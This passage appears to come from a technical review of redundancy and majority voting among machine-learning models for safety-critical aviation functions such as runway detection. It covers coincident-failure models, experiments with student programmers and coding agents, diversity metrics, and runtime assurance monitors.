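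Adding versions can even make the system less reliable. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote among many programs will almost certainly fail on it too. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of programs fail. For runway networks, such inputs might be images in which fog hides most of the runway.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. If one of two emergency cooling pumps does not start, conditions are probably stressful for both, so the second is more likely than usual to fail. Treating hardware faults as independent is therefore also an approximation.

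The Eckhardt–Lee formula gives the average over all the pairs that developers might have produced, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues add that θ(*x*) is hard to estimate because doing so requires many separately developed programs. Estimating it is easier for neural networks, since a developer can train dozens of them and count how many fail on each image, although the estimate will be only as good as the collection of images.

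### Development methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B. The probability that a version from each fails on the same input becomes

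P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the hard inputs in the runway example show low sun and the other half show fog. Type A networks fail on 20% of low-sun images, type B networks fail on 20% of fog images, and each type fails on 1 in 10,000 of its other inputs. A single network of either type still fails on about 1.1 inputs in 1,000. Two type A networks fail together on about 2 inputs in 10,000, while a type A and a type B network fail together on about 2 in 10 million, fewer than the 1.2 in a million expected if their failures were independent.

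This would be excellent for a comparator, but a majority vote needs a third channel. If that channel is another type A network, the two A networks can outvote B whenever they both fail in low sun, and the vote again fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000.

A third method with its own weakness might help, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that a two-out-of-three vote among three different methods can be less reliable than a single method. For example, low sun might make networks A and B fail, fog might make B and C fail, and a wet runway might make A and C fail. If each condition occurs on a separate 1% of approaches, each network fails on 2% of approaches, but the majority fails on 3%. Each network has two weaknesses and shares a different one with each of the other networks, so the vote fails in all three conditions.

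A negative correlation between methods is hard to establish. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from a large experiment with student programmers. They found a negative one in a second data set, but researchers had planted the errors in that experiment, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A weaker positive correlation is still useful, provided that the second method is about as reliable as the first. If the second method is much less reliable, two versions from the better method may be safer.

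### The beta-factor model

Engineers often use a simpler model for redundant hardware. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failures comes from common causes that hit every channel, and that all other failures are independent. For a vote of three,

P(vote fails) ≈ β*p* + 3[(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the vote fails on about 1 input in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the common-cause term, so reducing each channel's failure rate tenfold reduces the vote's failure rate only about tenfold. If the channels failed independently, the reduction would be a hundredfold.

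Littlewood reports published hardware values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. In one calculation from that literature, a two-out-of-three system had to fail with a probability below 10⁻³. If the channels failed independently, each could have a failure probability of up to 1.8 × 10⁻². Allowing for common causes lowered that limit to 5 × 10⁻³.

The weak point is the assumption that β is fixed. Littlewood suggests that β may rise as engineers improve the individual channels, if the improvements mostly remove failures that the channels do not share. This happens in the runway example. The β that matches the result for three networks is about 0.14 if each network fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs, and about 0.25 if each fails on 1 in 10,000. This improvement nearly halves the failure rate of a single network but hardly changes the vote's failure rate, because most of the vote's failures occur in low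 sun or fog.

In the beta-factor model, a fourth or fifth channel cannot reduce the common-cause term, but in the Eckhardt–Lee model, extra channels help on every input with a difficulty below one half. A β measured on three channels in clear weather is therefore a poor estimate for five channels or for fog.

### Experiments with separately written programs

The main experiments on independence used conventional programs, so they apply to ML components only by analogy. Programs and networks can fail for different reasons, since a programmer may misunderstand a rule of geometry and a network may learn the wrong feature from its training images. Direct measurements of coincident failures in neural networks are stronger evidence for the runway function. The software experiments are still useful because they tested separately developed versions on a million inputs, enough to detect rare coincident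 failures.

#### Student programmers

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

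Each of the 27 finished programs first had to pass 200 random tests. All of them then ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from the University of California also failed on all of them.

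Some of these failures came from the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that the development process had been too casual and the testing too light, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms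 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were available. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the stronger evidence, from a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The experiment used a development process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. Knight and Leveson report that its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently.

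One critic raised another objection, more relevant to aircraft, arguing that not every coincident failure should count because a voted system gives a wrong result only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no output when it should has also failed. Both points are fair, and for a landing function it is best to count wrong outputs and missing outputs separately.

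In the experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average vote of three programs failed on about 40. Littlewood and colleagues stress both this gain and the variation behind it, since some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment is sometimes cited as proof that voting among different programs does not work, but the researchers who ran it never claimed that.

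Aircraft makers also disagreed about whether to use diverse software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it in the A320 family, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

#### Coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with AI systems that write and test programs by themselves. They used the original specification and combined five such systems with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The team then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and tried all 17,296 possible groups of three.

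| Per million inputs | Student programmers, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Failures of the average single version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the average vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Expected if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting cut the average number of failures to a third, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, so voting had little to correct in many groups. More than half of the individual programs' failures came from one program, which was wrong on 10,469 inputs, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

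Those groups failed because many programs shared a mistake. One condition in the specification concerns the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the coding system often did not help. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

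Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The result supports voting as protection against an unusually bad version, but gives much less support for it as protection against mistakes that many versions are likely to make. These mistakes matter most once each version is good.

#### How much of the expected gain remains

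Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems of the kind set in programming contests, in five languages. The team measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a group of programs voting together, passed every test for a problem. They then calculated the *redundancy effectiveness*:

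effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the group's reliability with voting, and R_independent is the reliability it would have had with voting if its members had failed independently. A value of 1 means that voting produced all of the expected gain, and 0 means that it produced none.

Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, with an effectiveness of 0.43 and 0.44 respectively. When every program in a group came from the same language model, the effectiveness was only 0.27 and 0.24. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best model alone. The study did not include the largest models, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

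Failures coincided more strongly on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size. This fits the idea that difficult inputs cause many versions to fail at once. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures on different tests often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs contained the same reasoning error.

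Effectiveness is less suitable for systems that rarely fail, because it measures the share of avoidable failures that voting removed, whereas a safety engineer needs to know how many remain. Calculated from failure rates per input, effectiveness is 0.75 in the runway example, although the vote fails 77 times as often as it would if failures were independent. The average vote of three in the 1986 experiment would score about 0.94 and still fail about 40 times as often as independence predicts.

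### Measuring the failures that remain

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the combined system's reliability has to be measured, because independence can't be assumed. This takes as much testing as it would for a single component with the same target. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below 3.6 in a million, the figure that independence predicts in the runway example, would take about 1.3 million. Successive images from one landing approach are too similar to count as separate tests.

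Testing each condition separately makes moderate targets easier to reach. In the runway example, 1,000 images taken in low sun or fog would produce about 28 coincident failures. A random sample of all conditions would need about 100,000 images to produce as many. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of flights then gives the overall rate, but this calculation omits any difficult condition that nobody thought of.

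Engineers still cannot show that voting meets aviation's strictest limits on failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that components fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to accept it without proof.

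## Making models fail differently, and whether they do

A vote among runway networks corrects an error only if most of the networks are right on that image, so designers try to give the networks different weaknesses. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, warn that independent development does not guarantee design diversity, because people who work separately can still make the same choices. Designers have to vary the networks' architecture, training data and training method, because a network's weaknesses come from these.

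### What each difference removes

| Difference between channels | Common causes it removes | Common causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | Accidents of one training run | Architecture, training data, labels, camera |
| Network architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Training data, labels, camera |
| Training data | Gaps and misleading patterns in one dataset | A shared labelling instruction, conditions missing from both datasets |
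| Pretrained backbone | Weaknesses inherited from one earlier training | Data and labels of the final training, camera |
| Software framework and hardware | Bugs in one library or compiler, flaws in one type of chip | Everything the networks have learned |
| Development team | One team's mistakes and habits | Specification, public datasets and backbones that both teams use |
| Sensor type | Glare, dirt or faults that affect one type | Weather that blocks both types, errors in a shared runway map |
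| Non-learned algorithm as one channel | Flaws in training data and labels | Camera, runway map, specification |

Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs on the same data usually produce different networks. Using both guards against one run happening to turn out badly. But if no training image shows a snow-covered runway, neither network has learned to find one.

Separate datasets fill some of these gaps but can share a mistake in the labels. On some runways, the landing threshold lies several hundred metres beyond the start of the pavement. If the people labelling both datasets follow the same instruction, and it wrongly tells them to mark the start of the pavement, both networks will learn to mark the wrong place and the voter will detect no disagreement. Tests won't reveal the error if the test images were labelled using the same instruction.

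Developers often start with a *backbone*, the main part of a network already trained on a large general collection of images, and adapt it to their task. Two teams with separate data may download the same backbone and inherit its weaknesses. They may also work from the same specification. Ron and colleagues cite earlier research by Bishop, who identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as important sources of common faults. If a specification omits the large crosses that mark a closed runway, both teams may train networks that accept a closed runway.

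Running the networks on different chips with different software libraries gives the same protection as it does in conventional flight controls, but does not change what the networks have learned.

Glare in one camera affects every network that uses its images, and a second camera beside the first usually faces the same sun. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020) propose using visible-light, short-wave infrared and long-wave infrared sensors for a vision-guided landing, expecting that no single type can see through snow, fog and heavy rain. However, their design merges the three images before one main network processes them, so the sensors do not produce separate results that could outvote that network if it misreads the merged image.

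The same design includes a conventional program that looks for the outline of the runway and checks the network's position against it. This program can't inherit a flaw from the training data, although it may fail to find the runway in the same fog. Forsberg and colleagues consider neural networks far better than any alternative at detecting objects, so the conventional program may be much less capable and could often disagree with the network when the network is right. Their design is for an aircraft task, but they had built only a small part of it and did not measure how often its components were wrong at the same time.

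### Measures of shared failure

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, defines two measures for a group of classifiers. If *S* is the set of test inputs and *E*ᵢ is the set on which model *i* is wrong, then

Cov = 1 − |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂ ∩ …| / |*S*|

Cer = 1 − |*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ …| / |*S*|

Cov, the *coverage of errors*, is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right. Cer, the *certainty of accurate prediction*, is the share on which all of them are right. For a single model, both equal its accuracy. Adding a model can't lower the coverage or raise the certainty.

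Voting can fail even when coverage is high, because the voter can't identify which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside computer vision. At least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

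A safety engineer also needs to know how often the models do *not* all make the same error. Coverage is the same whether three models give different wrong answers or the same one, but a majority voter rejects the different answers and passes on the shared one. With only two classes, such as "runway" and "not runway", any two models that are wrong give the same answer.

For object detection, Nagao and Machida introduced versions of the two measures that count individual objects. For each image *x*, *O*(*x*) contains the real objects and any false detections, and *E*ᵢ(*x*) contains the objects that detector *i* missed or falsely reported. The measures are

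Cov_OD = 1 − average of |*E*₁(*x*) ∩ *E*₂(*x*) ∩ …| / |*O*(*x*)|

Cer_OD = 1 − average of |*E*₁(*x*) ∪ *E*₂(*x*) ∪ …| / |*O*(*x*)|

where the averages run over all images. Suppose an image shows three objects, and two detectors both find the first, only one finds the second and neither finds the third. For this image, Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. The older measures would both be zero, because neither detector gets the whole image right. Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any voting rule must lie between Cer_OD and Cov_OD.

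All these values are estimates from test data. Machida writes in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* that developers cannot obtain the full set of inputs on which a model fails or the distribution of inputs it will meet, and calls this a fundamental barrier.

### Changing the network

The measurements below come from handwritten digits, road signs, photographs, skin images, simulated driving and language models. None comes from an aircraft task, so they apply to runway networks only by analogy.

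In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) ran pairs of small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. Some networks were fully connected, and others were convolutional, a design that looks for local patterns in an image. They also varied the precision, using one or two bits for each parameter and intermediate value. A comparator accepted a digit only if both networks gave the same answer.

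| Pair | Both right | Same wrong digit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks, different precision | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional networks, different precision | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| One fully connected, one convolutional | 98.31% | 0.17% | 1.52% |

One of the convolutional networks misread 0.42% of the digits by itself, and the other misread 0.49%. Comparing their answers left 0.21% misread and undetected, half the first network's error rate. If the two had failed independently, both would have been wrong on only about 0.002% of the digits, and on some of those they would have given different wrong answers. Pairing the first network with a fully connected one reduced the undetected errors only slightly further, to 0.17%, and more than tripled the undecided cases.

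Doran and Reif found that each network in a pair recognised some digits that the other missed, although they had thought the weaker one might recognise only digits that the better one also recognised. Adding the scores of two convolutional networks made use of this difference and raised accuracy from 99.61%, for the best single network, to between 99.63% and 99.66%, a gain of two to five digits in 10,000.

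Machida compared a wider range of channels on the same 10,000 digits. The main model was a convolutional network that misread 109 of them. The second channel was either a different model, or the same network with a slightly altered image. The published coverages give the number of digits on which both channels failed:

| Second channel | Its own errors | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
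| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected network | 155 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 3.2 |
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 3.2 |
| Same network, image shifted by two pixels | 393 | 70 | 4.3 |
| Same network, image rotated by 20 degrees | 691 | 76 | 7.5 |
| Same network, noise added to the image | 128 | 93 | 1.4 |

A support vector machine separates classes by drawing boundaries between them, and a random forest combines many decision trees. Both work quite differently from a neural network, yet they shared more of its errors than the other two networks did. This is partly because they made more errors overall, which gave them more chances to share one.

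In both groups of three models, a majority vote was less reliable than the best model alone. The convolutional network, support vector machine and random forest had a coverage of 99.34%, but at least two of them were wrong on 193 digits, so Machida put the reliability of their vote at 98.07%. The independence formula predicted 99.85%, and the convolutional network alone reached 98.91%. The three neural networks had a higher coverage, 99.71%, but the published counts imply that at least two of them were wrong on 90 digits, one more than the best network misread by itself.

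Machida still considers voting useful when nobody knows which model will do best in a new environment. Voting then protects against an unusually bad version, as it did in the coding-agent experiment.

Common diversity scores can mislead a designer. One such score, *disagreement*, is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right. The random forest has a higher disagreement with the main network (2.4%) than the deeper network does (1.1%), which makes it look like the better partner. However, it shares 82 errors with the main network, while the deeper network shares 46. Its disagreement is higher because it makes more errors that the main network doesn't make.

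*Error consistency*, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains in detail, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*A*_observed − *A*_chance) / (1 − *A*_chance)

Here *A* is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. Researchers proposed κ for comparing networks with people, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that it can compare any two classifiers. For the main network and the random forest, κ is about 0.40, which looks moderate even though the two fail together about 26 times as often as they would if they failed independently. For safety purposes, the count of coincident failures is more informative than κ.

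Rosales and colleagues tested architecture on a larger scale, with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They tried all 364 possible groups of three from 14 trained models. In the vast majority of groups, majority voting was less accurate than the group's best member. Averaging the models' raw scores worked better. On artificially damaged images, the average accuracy of a group's members predicted the gain from combining them better than either of two diversity measures. A designer should therefore not accept much weaker networks to gain diversity.

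The architectures did have different weaknesses. Lines across the images reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, from 76% to 35%, but reduced that of a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, only from 81% to 61%. Wrong answers also varied more within a group of different architectures than within groups of networks that shared an architecture but had been trained to differ. This helps a voter, which can detect an error when the wrong answers differ. Training networks explicitly to disagree did not make the group more resistant to damaged images.

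Nagao and Machida's driving simulation produced a similar result for object detection. They tested all 35 possible groups of three from a set of seven detectors. Three detectors from the YOLO family had a Cov_OD of 0.869, so 13.1% of errors were common to all three. RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had a Cov_OD of 0.947, so they had only 5.3% of errors in common.

This coverage did little to improve the combined output. Under the consensus rule, the best of the 35 groups had a mean average precision of 0.571, below the 0.588 of RetinaNet alone. The rule discards objects that only one detector found, and these accounted for much of the coverage. Keeping every object that any detector found gave 0.593 at best.

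Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has a low Cer_OD with each of the first two, but their own results show that this rule is not reliable. YOLOv5n has a lower Cer_OD with each of FCOS and SSD than YOLOv11n does, yet adding it to that pair raises Cov_OD only to 0.937, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. A low Cer_OD may mean that a detector has different strengths, or only that it makes more errors.

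### Changing the training data or the backbone

Doran and Reif split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a convolutional network on each. One network read 99.42% of the test digits correctly and the other 99.56%. Adding the networks' output scores gave 99.57% accuracy, almost the same as the 99.58% of one network trained on all the images. Results at two other precisions were similar. Splitting the data weakened each network about as much as combining the two helped. In another test, changing the order of the training images made no difference to the output.

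This experiment provides little evidence about independently collected data, because both halves of its dataset came from the same collection. They had the same kind of handwriting and labels, so they shared most of the gaps that a second dataset might fill. Runway images from different airports, seasons and cameras could differ much more.

Using several networks seems to help much less when they share an origin. Rosales and colleagues took 11 smaller networks from one large network. These differed in width and depth but shared trained parameters. None of the 165 possible groups of three improved on its best member by as much as 0.04%. The networks were also similar in size and design, so the shared parameters may not be the only reason for this result.

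*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in language models. When two models of the Llama family were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% across all pairs in that dataset. One of the two was a text model extended to process images, which is consistent with both having the same base. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that models adapted from the same foundation model tend to do well or badly together across several datasets. This is weaker evidence about voting, which depends on whether the models fail on the same input.

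Using models from different developers helped only a little. In a dataset of 349 language models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. Sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement and sharing an architecture with about 8, so most of the agreement had some other source.

### Changing the input or the sensor

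A designer with only one good network can run it on several versions of each image. In Machida's digit experiment, this worked less well than using a second neural network. Adding noise to the image corrected only 16 of the 109 original errors. Shifting the image corrected 39 but introduced 323 new ones.

The ranking was different on about 2,500 images of Belgian road signs, of which the convolutional network misread 130. The support vector machine shared 93 of these errors, the deeper network 96, the original network with rotated images 102, and the fully connected network 106. Rotating the images therefore led to slightly fewer shared errors than changing to a fully connected architecture.

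However, it was harmful for some signs. The network misread 3 of 45 stop signs in the original images and 31 after a rotation of 20 degrees. All the versions together covered no more stop signs than the original images alone, and all of them were right on only 29% of the stop signs. Rotating a runway image could cause similar errors, since the runway's angle in the image is part of what the network has to measure.

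Doran and Reif rotated 11 images of the digit 8 that a network had misread. The network read each one correctly at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. But Doran and Reif knew the right answer in advance. In flight, the voter would have to choose among the answers at different angles with no correct answer to check them against.

Real differences between inputs should help more than artificial ones. Nagao and Machida compared up to five cameras feeding one detector with up to five detectors using one camera:

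| Number of channels | Cov_OD, more cameras | Cov_OD, more detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 |

Using five cameras reduced the share of errors common to every channel from 19.4% to 9.7%, and using five detectors reduced it to 4.4%. This favours using different detectors, but the comparison is uneven. Most of the added detectors were better than the original one, while every added camera did worse because it was off-centre. The cameras were also of the same type and close together, so the experiment can't show what an infrared sensor would add in glare or fog.

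It may be best to vary both the models and their inputs. Wen and Machida (2023), in *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics*, tested three networks on five road-sign datasets, using original, noisy and slightly rotated versions of the images. Giving each network a different version tended to be the most reliable arrangement. They describe the effect of the input as the probability that a model fails on one version of an image given that it failed on another. In Machida's digit experiment, this probability is 0.85 for added noise and 0.64 for a shift.

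Wen and Machida also used such measures to predict the reliability of each arrangement, and most predictions were within 1.7 percentage points of the observed reliability. A few thousand samples were enough for fairly good estimates on some datasets. The predictions are precise enough to help choose between designs, but not to assess a landing function that may fail only once in many thousands of approaches.

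On this evidence, adding a different network of similar quality usually helps more than altering the image, and dividing a fixed dataset adds almost nothing. None of these experiments tested a different type of sensor. The argument for using one is that no network can recover a runway that glare has erased from the image.

### Images that defeat every network

Some images are hard for nearly all models, as the difficulty model predicts. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes a test in which every model misclassified the same 823 skin images. If each image had been equally likely to fool a model, the expected number would have been between 0 and 3. Possible explanations include ambiguous images, biases from training, and shared training data and architectures. The cause matters to a designer because different training data may fix a gap that all the networks share, but only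 another sensor can help if the image doesn't contain the necessary information.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) suggests that altering the input helps least with errors that many models share, which are the errors most likely to defeat a vote. The study took images that a model had misclassified and tested whether the model kept the same wrong answer after small changes to the image. In one set of tests, it did so 61% of the time when at least three quarters of the models from other families had made the same error, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter had. In a more varied set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The study did not control for the models' confidence, so the agreement itself may not explain the difference.

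*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture may not reverse it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more agreement between more accurate models. Nobody has shown that runway networks follow this pattern, but if they do, β would rise as the networks improve, as Littlewood suggested for redundant hardware.

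### Attacks that transfer between networks

An *adversarial* input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network fail. An attacker who can't inspect the aircraft's networks can design the alteration on a different network. The attack *transfers* if it also fools the aircraft's networks. Forsberg and colleagues say adversarial attacks are of specific interest in autonomous landing.

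The road-sign experiment by Gao and colleagues provides some evidence that attacks transfer between networks. The three networks had different architectures but the same training images, and their majority vote was wrong on about 38% of the German signs under the weaker PGD attack. If all three received the same altered images, at least two of them misread each of those signs.

Gao and colleagues do not report which network they used to create the altered images for the voting test, so the test does not directly measure transfer. The results still suggest that transfer occurred, because these images misled EfficientNetB0 almost as often as the ones in its own test did, and, judging by the scores in the comparison of voting rules, the two sets of images were probably different.

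The damage varied with the data and the attack method. On Arabic road signs, the stronger PGD attack raised the majority vote's error rate from 0.4% to 9.4%, while the simpler FGSM attack hardly affected it.

All these attacks changed the pixels of a stored image. Someone attacking a landing aircraft would need access to the image data or have to place a pattern on the ground that works from changing distances and in changing light. A painted pattern that fools a visible-light network might not appear in a long-wave infrared image. Different sensors may therefore be a better defence than different architectures, but neither Gao nor Forsberg tested this.

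## What the system does when the models disagree

Suppose three runway networks estimate that the aircraft is 2,000, 2,150 and 2,400 metres from the runway, and the voter's tolerance at that range is 50 metres. No two networks agree, so the voter has no valid position to pass on. The aircraft is still descending along its path at 70 metres per second, and the rest of the system has to keep it safe.

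### Four possible responses

The simplest response is to withhold the position. The voter marks its output invalid, and every system that receives the output has to react correctly to that label. Fenn and colleagues point out that engineers who design a system to block bad outputs implicitly treat loss of function as less serious than a bad output. This is usually right for an advisory display, because if the runway symbol disappears, the pilots still have the view outside and their other instruments.

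When no pilot is on board, the guidance software steers directly by the position, so withholding the position is safe only if another automatic function takes over in time. A remote pilot may be too slow, because an aircraft 30 metres above the ground on a three-degree path is about eight seconds from touchdown.

The system can also briefly hold the last good value, as the avionics voter by AP and colleagues does. This works for short faults as long as the value changes slowly or predictably and the hold has a strict time limit.

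ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian report on Qantas flight 72, describes how holding an earlier sensor value failed to protect an Airbus A330 in 2008. Three units measured the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two deviated, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. One unit began to send brief false spikes labelled as valid, while the other two worked normally throughout. The algorithm could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the sudden movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

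This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Networks might produce intermittent errors much more often, for instance when an aircraft flies through broken cloud. A designer would therefore need to test the hold against repeated disagreements as well as single ones.

A third response is to switch to a backup function, such as satellite navigation. The backup must be ready when the networks disagree and must not depend on whatever caused the disagreement. In the simplest design, the main function detects its own failure and hands over to the backup, but Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that ML perception systems can diagnose themselves. Disagreement among several networks provides part of the signal needed to trigger the switch. The backup may be as capable as the networks or only good enough to "limp home", depending partly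 on how often the aircraft will need it.

The last response is to fly a safe manoeuvre. On a landing approach this is usually a *go-around*, in which the aircraft stops descending, adds power and climbs away. To do this, the aircraft needs a clear climb path, enough fuel or battery charge, and a way to navigate without the networks.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on road vehicles, states the general condition. From every state the vehicle can reach, the safety system must have at least one verified safe action that leads to another state with the same property. A car can often meet this condition by stopping, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and an aircraft that can hover can do so only until its battery runs low. An aircraft that goes around still has to land. If low sun caused the disagreement, a second approach in the same direction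 may well end in another go-around, so the aircraft needs a different runway or a different source of guidance.

A designer can combine these responses. At a height of 300 metres, the aircraft might keep using its last position estimate for half a second and then switch to satellite navigation. At 30 metres, with no backup accurate enough for touchdown, it might go around at once.

### Runtime assurance

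None of these responses begins if the networks agree on the wrong runway. *Runtime assurance* can catch such an error because it does not rely on disagreement. Trusted parts surround an untrusted function and take control away from it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard, offers this as an alternative to assuring the function during design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the architecture as it stood in the draft of that edition:

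1. An input manager checks the incoming data for validity and consistency, and passes only trusted data to the other trusted parts.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the untrusted function's output, with predefined limits.
3. If the monitor finds a violation, a switch disconnects the untrusted function.
4. A recovery function, the assured backup, takes over and keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

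*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a basic switching rule. The monitor predicts the state that the requested command would produce one time step later. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup's command. For example, suppose an aircraft is 40 metres above the ground and must be no lower than 35 metres one second later. The monitor would allow a descent of 4 metres per second, which would leave the aircraft at 36 metres. At 7 metres per second the aircraft would end up at 33 metres, so the backup would level it off instead. The limit has to be high enough for the aircraft to recover after the switch, because it cannot stop descending instantly.

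The aircraft may later return control to the network, but designers have to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

Nagarajan and colleagues use the term *coverage* for the conditions in which this protection works. For each condition in which the network will operate, designers need a monitor that can detect the network's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. For instance, a monitor that checks only height would not detect an approach to the wrong parallel runway. Designers would have to add a check of sideways position or exclude airports with parallel runways.

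In a vote, the channels have equal standing, so two wrong networks can overrule one that is right. Under runtime assurance, a monitor can overrule the network, but the network cannot overrule the monitor, however confident its output is. A mistaken monitor can therefore overrule a network that is right, and the flight then continues on a backup that may perform worse. Voting, by contrast, can mask one channel's error with no loss of performance.

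The rate of undetected errors depends on two probabilities:

P(undetected error) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the network is wrong)

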